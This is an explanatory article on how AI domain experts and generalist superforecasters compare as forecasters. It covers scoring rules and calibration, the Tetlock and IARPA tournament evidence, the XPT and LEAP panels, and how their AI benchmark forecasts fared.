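# Combining AI experts and generalist forecasters on questions about AI

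## The two kinds of forecaster and how their forecasts are scored

Two kinds of forecaster can estimate the probability of a future development in AI. Domain experts build AI, study it, or work in a field it may change. Generalist forecasters usually know less about AI but have a record of accurate probability forecasts on many kinds of events. Policymakers have long consulted experts, but generalists of proven accuracy became easy to find only in the 2010s, when large forecasting tournaments began to score thousands of people on the same questions.

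The two kinds can give quite different answers. In August and September 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, generalists and the public, asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute singled out in 2000. The median expert put the chance at 20.4%. Dan Mayland, a professional generalist, put it at 40%, as he explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. (The median of the panel's other generalists was close to the experts', at 20.5%.)

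A reader given forecasts of 20% and 40% could side with the experts because they know the subject, side with Mayland because of his record, or settle on 30%. The choice depends on how well each kind of forecaster has done on questions that now have answers, and measuring that requires a way to score a probability.

### Experts, generalists and superforecasters

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the question's subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's organizers recruited 339 experts, including heavily cited machine-learning scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Whether they count as experts depends on the question. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in the survey that included the Millennium Prize question: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry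 professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Mathematicians had no category of their own, though at least one answered, so the "median expert" on this mathematics question probably specialized in another field.

The same survey included a question on what share of revenue from newly approved drugs will come from drugs that AI discovered. A machine-learning researcher can judge how fast the models will improve, but the answer also depends on how long clinical trials and regulatory reviews take, which a specialist in drug approval knows more about. The machine-learning researcher is also a layperson on how hospitals adopt software and which steps of laboratory work depend on manual skill.

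Generalist forecasters work across many subjects, and recruiters choose them for forecasting skill instead of knowledge of the field. The best-known generalists are the superforecasters, whose name comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournament had four seasons of about nine months each, and its questions were mostly geopolitical. The Good Judgment Project, which won, picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each season, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Team members could share information and received a team score as well as their own (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*).

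According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), many of the original superforecasters stayed on as professionals at Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, which also added new ones. Forecasters can earn the title either by placing in the top 2% in one year of the IARPA tournament or by achieving high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, the company's public forecasting website. Murphy and colleagues accept both routes. Most superforecasters came through the tournament.

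Selecting forecasters this way requires many questions that resolve quickly, and most of the tournament's questions had deadlines less than a year away. The title of superforecaster is therefore evidence of skill at short-range political forecasting. It doesn't establish how far that skill carries over to AI in 2030 or 2040, and the common claim that superforecasters beat experts needs its own evidence. Superforecasters can also know a lot about AI. Mayland, for example, is a superforecaster who co-authored the LEAP paper.

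### Probabilities, quantiles and resolution rules

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gives a single probability. On a question about a quantity or a date, forecasters usually give quantiles, which are values the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert saw a 25% chance that the top AI companies' value per employee in 2026 would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. The 50th percentile is the forecaster's median.

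Quantile forecasts are easy to misread as probabilities. Mayland's median forecast was that 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 would be in driverless cars, while the median expert's forecast was 7.3%. Both figures are predicted shares of trips.

A forecast date can depend on an unstated condition, such as the event happening by a certain year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

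It also matters whether a range describes one person's uncertainty or disagreement between people. On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. This 10% to 50% range reflects disagreement among the experts, and each of them may have been less uncertain than it suggests.

A forecasting question is resolved once its answer is known and its forecasts can be scored. The rules for deciding the answer can matter as much as the event. For the Millennium Prize question, Mayland looked up the Clay Institute's conditions, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. He gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of the wait. Even a correct proof published in late 2026 could not count before late 2028.

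The phrase "substantially assist" was more open to interpretation. LEAP's organizers tied it to whether five specialist mathematicians would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably unachievable without AI. Even so, forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to read the phrase more broadly than those who gave low ones. Some of the difference between their forecasts may therefore come from how they read the question.

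### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Here is how forecasts of 80% and 60% fare under each:

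| Forecast | Event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happens | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| 80% | does not happen | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |
| 60% | happens | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 |
| 60% | does not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |

A forecaster who says 80% gets a better Brier score than one who says 60% by 0.12 if the event happens, and a worse score by 0.28 if it does not. Saying 80% therefore gives a better average score only if such events happen more than 70% of the time. (Under the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 71%.) Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question.

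Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice those on the other scale and the worst possible score is 2, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. The IARPA tournament used the original formula, which gives 0.5 to a forecaster who always forecasts 50%.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, describes a simpler rule that is not proper, in which the score is just the probability given to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who states the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who states 5% scores 0.80.

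Prizes can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecaster in second place near the end of a winner-takes-all contest has reason to state more extreme probabilities than he believes. A cut-off at the top 2% presumably creates some of the same temptation, though gambling is less likely to work over a long season.

The two scores differ most near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. In the second case, the same move worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

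### Calibration, luck and fair comparison

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. About 80% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% will occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 50 of 100 events will occur, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster gives 80% to 50 of the events, of which 40 occur, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 occur. She is just as well calibrated, but she scores 0.16 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. A third sorts the events as she does but says 95% and 5%, and his overconfidence worsens his score to about 0.18.

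MacKay sets out the general formula, given here with the signs turned so that lower is better:

mean Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − f)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)²

N is the number of questions, and f is the share of all the events that occur. Group k contains the Nₖ questions to which the forecaster gives probability qₖ, and fₖ is the share of those events that occur. The first term depends only on the questions. The second is the credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones, and the third is the penalty for bad calibration. For the overconfident forecaster, the three terms are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.0225. Knowledge of a field ought to help mainly with the second term, and practice at scored forecasting with the third.

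Scores from different question sets are not comparable because the first term varies with the questions. For example, a forecaster who always forecasts the average frequency of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments. A fair test of experts against generalists has to ask both groups the same questions at about the same time, since those who answer later have more information.

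Telling a better forecaster from a worse one also takes many questions. Suppose that every event has an 80% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 80% and another 60%. After ten questions, the worse forecaster has a 12% chance of being ahead on the Brier score and a 20% chance of a tie. After fifty, the chance of being ahead is about 3%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. One year of unusually fast progress can push dozens of answers in the same direction, so fifty AI questions may be no better evidence of skill than a handful of unrelated ones.

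### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters make their forecasts in two ways, and most use both. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* defines the outside view as extrapolating from how similar past situations turned out. An event's base rate is how often it happened in those situations. The inside view starts from the details of the case at hand.

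By 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within five years is about 18%. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prizes, about a century old on average by his rough estimate. One solution in about 700 problem-years implies only about a 4% chance that at least one of the remaining six will be solved within five years. The choice of comparison cases thus changes the base rate about fourfold, and neither estimate accounts for AI.

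Mayland's 40% came mostly from the inside view. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland said this influenced his forecast most. Many of the panelists with low forecasts relied on the base rate and the two-year rule.

On driverless cars he worked the other way round, starting from a measured share of 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024 and assuming that it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Then he asked what could break the trend, such as a serious accident followed by a regulatory backlash. So the outside and inside views are not exclusive to generalists and experts respectively.

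### Three kinds of question about AI

Some questions ask about scores on capability tests. LEAP's panelists have forecast results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, and on a measure from the evaluation group METR of the longest software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. These questions often resolve within months, so forecasters soon have a track record. Machine-learning researchers are fully expert in the subject.

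Other questions concern effects in the world, such as the driverless share of ride-hailing trips or, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. These effects depend on regulators, budgets and the state of health systems as well as on AI capabilities, and the relevant expert may never have trained a model. The Millennium Prize question is a borderline case, since it concerns a capability but can't be resolved until journals and a prize committee have acted.

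The remaining questions are about distant or catastrophic outcomes, and many will not resolve for decades. For AGI, LEAP resorts to asking whether more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. This is an intersubjective question, meaning one settled by a panel's later opinion.

Scores help little with catastrophes, even when the deadline is near. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. If two forecasters gave those two probabilities for the same scenario, one would consider the catastrophe about twelve times as likely as the other did, but their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0001 if 2030 passed without one.

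## The record of experts and generalists on subjects other than AI

The belief that good generalists forecast better than experts grew out of two projects on world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He and Barbara Mellers led the second, the Good Judgment Project, which won the intelligence forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. The claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30% came from this second project.

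### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock collected forecasts for almost 20 years. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book for general readers, this earlier study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, and that they divided ten points among three outcomes on each question, such as a country's economic growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock compared them with an imaginary chimp that gives every outcome one chance in three.

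The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* were barely more accurate than random guessing. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Experts were no more accurate inside their own speciality than outside it. Simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and statistical models did much better. But the experts were far more accurate than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which popular accounts of the book rarely mention.

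In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had dropped any question an expert would find dumb. Experts agree on those questions and probably get them right. Collins adds that the fixed answers helped the chimp, because an economist who knows that growth of 50% is out of the question gets no credit for it when all three options are plausible. Both objections weaken the comparison with the chimp more than the comparison with the extrapolation rules, which were tested on the same questions and options as the experts.

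The "dilettantes" whom many people remember as matching the experts in Tetlock's study had PhDs too, and were only forecasting outside their own area, so the study did not test skilled generalists. Gavin Leech found this when he went back to the book for Leech and Yagudin (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence by the consultancy Arb Research. Tetlock's result is that narrow specialization adds little to a broad training in politics or economics.

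Style of thinking did separate the more accurate experts from the less accurate. Tetlock found that foxes, his name for experts who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea. But the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors were in different directions and largely cancelled out.

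### The tournament and the 30% claim

The intelligence tournament included the skilled generalists that the 2005 study lacked. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events over two years. The participants were amateurs with above-average intelligence and political knowledge, so they did not represent the general public.

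The analysts made their forecasts on a separate system, a prediction market that IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened in 2010 on the intelligence agencies' classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) recounts the market's history. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded for points instead of money. About 4,300 people had made some 190,000 forecasts by the time the funding ran out in 2020.

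The claim became public on November 1, 2013, when David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Karvetski (2021) repeated the claim for Good Judgment Inc in *Superforecasters*, describing the forecasters as "over 30% more accurate". In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues still wrote that elite forecasters working in teams were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

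The usual support for these statements is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the program at IARPA, and his colleagues. Leech and Yagudin report its main result. On 139 questions, the analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, which is about 35% lower. (These scores are presumably on the tournament's doubled scale.)

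### How much of the gap belongs to the forecasters

The two sides combined their forecasts differently. The analysts' probability was a market price, while the project's came from a formula that pooled the latest forecasts of selected participants, giving more weight to those with a better record, more expertise and a more promising psychological profile. The formula then extremized the result, pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. Goldstein's team chose this formula after the fact because it was the most accurate of the project's methods, though they noted that several others came within 2% of it.

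The project also ran its own prediction market, which allowed a fairer comparison. Leech and Yagudin found that it did about as well as the analysts' market. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), their later review for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the generalists' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. If that figure compares the two markets, the generalists' market scored about 0.21. The gap would then be only 0.02 when both sides use a market, and the other 0.06 of the 0.08 gap would appear when the generalists switch to the formula. The plain average of the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market.

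AI Impacts quotes an account from inside the project that supports the same conclusion. According to that account, the project led the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, about the same margin by which the superforecasters were beating the project's own market. On those figures, the analysts were about as accurate as the amateurs who traded in the project's market.

However, nobody applied the formula to the analysts' forecasts, so any estimate of its effect on their score is a guess. Markets also aren't always the weaker method. In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between markets and "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The formula probably explains part of the 35%, but the data don't show how much.

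It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting in government, pointed out in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Participants picked their own questions, so they may have kept to their fields or chosen to forecast outside them. If they did forecast outside them, the comparison understates the value of expertise. But self-selection may have biased the comparison in the analysts' favor. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell* that the market's users were a small, self-selected group, who may have been better at numerical forecasting than their colleagues.

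The two groups probably also differed in effort. The 743 amateurs averaged about 200 forecasts each in two years, while the 4,300 users of the analysts' market averaged 44 over the market's whole existence. A small group of those users may have traded much more than the average, but people who rarely return to a question will miss relevant news.

Good Judgment conceded much of this. Two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, wrote that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that the formula used forecasts from regular forecasters as well as superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin had made the same mistake and corrected their text. The executives also doubted that Ignatius had taken his 30% from the Goldstein study, since fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared.

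They did offer an indirect argument for the superforecasters. In the season after the Goldstein comparison, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the formula's. Since the formula had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. This is the best argument for something like the original claim, but it combines results from two seasons with different questions. It also compares the most accurate 2% of a large pool of amateurs with analysts who had not been selected for accuracy. A market of the best 2% of analysts might have done just as well. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Yagudin's doubts go against his own interest, since he co-leads a forecasting group.

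Secret information has sometimes helped a great deal. From early December 2021, US intelligence rated the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as notable, and later as very high. According to the Institute for Progress review, Metaculus forecasters did not put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February, and on February 18, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. One event can't show which group is better overall, but a group that is more accurate on average may still do much worse on particular questions.

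### Forecasts of epidemics

The closest thing to a fair test outside politics concerned infectious disease. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, recruited 562 volunteers, who forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. Just over half were public-health professionals. Another 132 or so were skilled forecasters whom the company Hypermind had vetted on its business and geopolitical market, and only 11 of those reported any professional background in health. The paper's counts allow a rough breakdown of who reached the top ten:

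| Background | Participants | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Health profession and vetted forecaster | 11 | 2 |
| Vetted forecaster only | 121 | 3 |
| Health profession only | about 380 | 5 |
| Neither | about 50 | 0 |

The winner was a public-health professional who was also a vetted forecaster. Ten places are too few to rank the groups with confidence, but people with both public-health and forecasting skills did well for the size of their group.

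An unpublished extension of this project found the experienced forecasters 3% more accurate than the experts. People who were both did best, according to the Institute for Progress review. The 3% gap may not hold for other experts, because these had all volunteered for a forecasting contest. Using a crowd instead of an individual forecaster mattered far more than which crowd was used. On the 54 questions that allow the comparison, the average participant had a Brier score of 0.466, no better than chance. A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and a tuned formula for combining them scored 0.245.

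COVID-19 produced more comparisons, most of them small. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* reports that, early in the pandemic, the predictions of 18 epidemiological experts averaged 20,000 US cases for a date when the count was 122,653. Only three of the 18 gave an 80% range that contained the outcome. This is weaker evidence against the experts than it appears, because their errors were not independent and a single surprise could make most of them wrong at once.

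The organizers later put the same questions to the experts and to Metaculus, which had joined by the tenth survey. After four joint surveys, Metaculus could score only eight questions that had clearly resolved. The experts were slightly ahead at first, but an update to the comparison reports that Metaculus overtook them as more results came in. Eight questions about one epidemic can't show which group was more skilled.

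A much larger survey has clearer numbers, although its non-experts were ordinary members of the public, not skilled generalists. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size*, 2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The median forecast was 30,000 deaths among experts and 20,000 among laypeople. The official count was 75,346. Respondents also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. For deaths, 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the laypeople's contained the official count.

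Professional knowledge clearly helped here, but both groups' forecasts were far too low. Any weighted average of their medians would have fallen between 20,000 and 30,000, less than half the true figure, so using the experts' median alone was the best available choice.

Combining experts and non-experts can produce better forecasts than either group alone when their errors differ. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024) reports that, for two-week forecasts of UK cases and deaths, the median of everyone's forecasts beat both the self-described experts' median and the non-experts'. On cases, the experts' error score was about 6% worse than the whole crowd's. Some of that gain may come from the crowd's larger size, since a typical forecast drew on only eight experts and about eleven non-experts.

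### What to expect on questions about AI

In their 2023 review, Leech and Yagudin concluded that top forecasters have a small average advantage over experts in the fields that researchers have studied. They suspected an edge of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability forecasting. An edge of 3% would lower a Brier score of 0.200 to 0.194, and an edge of 10% would lower it to 0.180. Neither edge justifies ignoring a machine-learning researcher who has thought hard about a question.

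Most of this evidence comes from short-term geopolitical questions, and the disease questions ran for only 47 days on average. Much of what tournament forecasters practice is revising their forecasts week by week as news comes in, which nobody can do with a forecast of AI's effects in 2035.

The subject of a question may matter as much as its horizon. A careful amateur can learn most of what is public about an election in an afternoon, but not how training methods affect a model's abilities. Leech and Yagudin put a 40% probability on the view that expertise could bring significant returns in fields such as machine learning, and that it might be better to look for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting. Before seeing any results on AI, one should therefore expect top generalists to have a small edge at most, and more likely on questions about politics and adoption than about what models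 can do. In the first large test that included AI questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

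## Who forecast AI capabilities better

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A later post by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps these two figures.) The tournament had 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other threats to humanity. The experts came from all of these fields, so only some knew machine learning.

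On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, and a typical one would have ranked near the 3rd percentile of the participants.

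### The XPT's questions about AI

The experts did better on AI. Three of the resolved questions were about the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems: MATH (school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

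| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A benchmark question has many possible answers, so 25% is less poor than it would be on a yes-or-no question. Even so, both groups had expected much lower scores.

The size of the experts' lead depends on the scoring rule. If the Olympiad forecasts are treated as yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.835, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic scores are ln 0.023 = −3.77 and ln 0.086 = −2.45, a much wider gap, because the experts had considered the gold medal almost four times as likely. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and −0.69, far better than either group. *Hurtling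 through 2026* reports that several AI systems have since earned a perfect 42 out of 42, at the July 2026 Olympiad.

Four questions provide only weak evidence. The experts gave the four outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four answers depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If the questions amount to a single question, the results favor the experts by only about 3 to 1.

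The AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of language models. Climate experts also expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

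The experts who took part were also unusual. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement expect powerful AI soon. A different sample of machine-learning researchers might have forecast slower progress.

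In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind, whose forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the following year's forecasts and ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks, and he had to judge the XPT forecasts against Metaculus's later forecasts because the XPT deadline was still a year away. According to an analysis for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Metaculus forecasts had also been too low in an earlier AI tournament.

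Steinhardt also suspects that the experts may simply have heard about Google's Minerva model before they made their forecasts, which would explain part of their lead. Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the deadline for the XPT's first round of forecasts. In that round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% by 2024. The experts' forecasts were much higher.

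### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

LEAP, which the institute launched in June 2025, has many more AI experts than the XPT had. According to Murphy and colleagues, its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Roughly once a month, panelists answer a survey of five or six questions and explain their answers, and the organizers award prizes under proper scoring rules. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median expert spent 44.

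People who work at the leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. To compensate, the organizers give these employees' answers extra weight, and they report that this changes the results little.

Superforecasters and experts agreed more than the XPT results would suggest. Their forecasts relevant to the speed of AI progress were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%. The average superforecaster gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI matching or beating the best humans in most fields, while the average expert gave 23%.

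Some of these forecasts can now be checked. The fullest check is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025, so he was also scoring himself. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with the results that he and the institute report.

| Question | When asked | Median expert | Result |
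|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Summer 2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 14% by end of 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software tasks done with 80% success (METR) | Apr.–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves, or helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 | Apparently solved in September 2026; not yet formally validated, and can't count before September 2028 |

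FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems, many of which would take a doctoral student days. The best AI score was 19% when the survey opened. The median member of the public expected 50% by the end of 2030, and the median expert expected 75%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more, a score AI passed more than four years before that date. Todd was one of the more optimistic panelists, forecasting 97% for 2030, but his forecast was also years too late.

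LiveCodeBench Pro is less reliable evidence because its hard set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. The institute confirmed that the question would resolve at 33% or higher, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. GPT-5.2's score means it solved five problems, and Todd's figure would mean eight if it is for the same set. The previous leaders had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different problems. The median expert expected AI to solve about two problems by the end of 2026. That forecast was clearly too low, by at least three problems, but a difference of a few problems can't measure how far AI had run ahead of expectations in general.

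On the Millennium Prize question, a forecaster can be wrong about AI and still score well. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years. Because of the Clay Institute's two-year rule, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no" either way, while the 2030 question will probably resolve as "yes" if the solution holds up. Mayland, the superforecaster who had read the rules, gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. If the questions resolve that way, his Brier scores will be 0.0004 and 0.36. The median expert will score 0.01 and 0.63, and the median superforecaster will also score 0.63 for 2030.

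Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 "woefully off". It was woefully off as a forecast of what AI would do in mathematics, but it will get an excellent score as an answer to LEAP's question. Mayland pays attention to the rules, as tournaments typically train forecasters to do. This helps with the question as written but is little help to a reader who wants to know what AI will be able to do.

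Todd ranks superforecasters and the public last overall because they underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who stretched their six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well. He also gives a high rating to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

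The company leaders' place in this ranking is the hardest to defend. Most of them made loose public statements without probabilities, which can't be scored like a panelist's forecasts, so the result depends on which statements one picks. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, a prediction one LEAP expert called "a fantastic dud". Todd's finding that experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks is much better supported, because both groups gave numerical forecasts for specific dates.

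### When superforecasters became the faster group

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer consistently expected less progress than experts. In one question from Wave 8 of its LEAP survey, run from April 20 to May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

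The organizers also repeated a question from the first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 means a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the groups. They expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median year of 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

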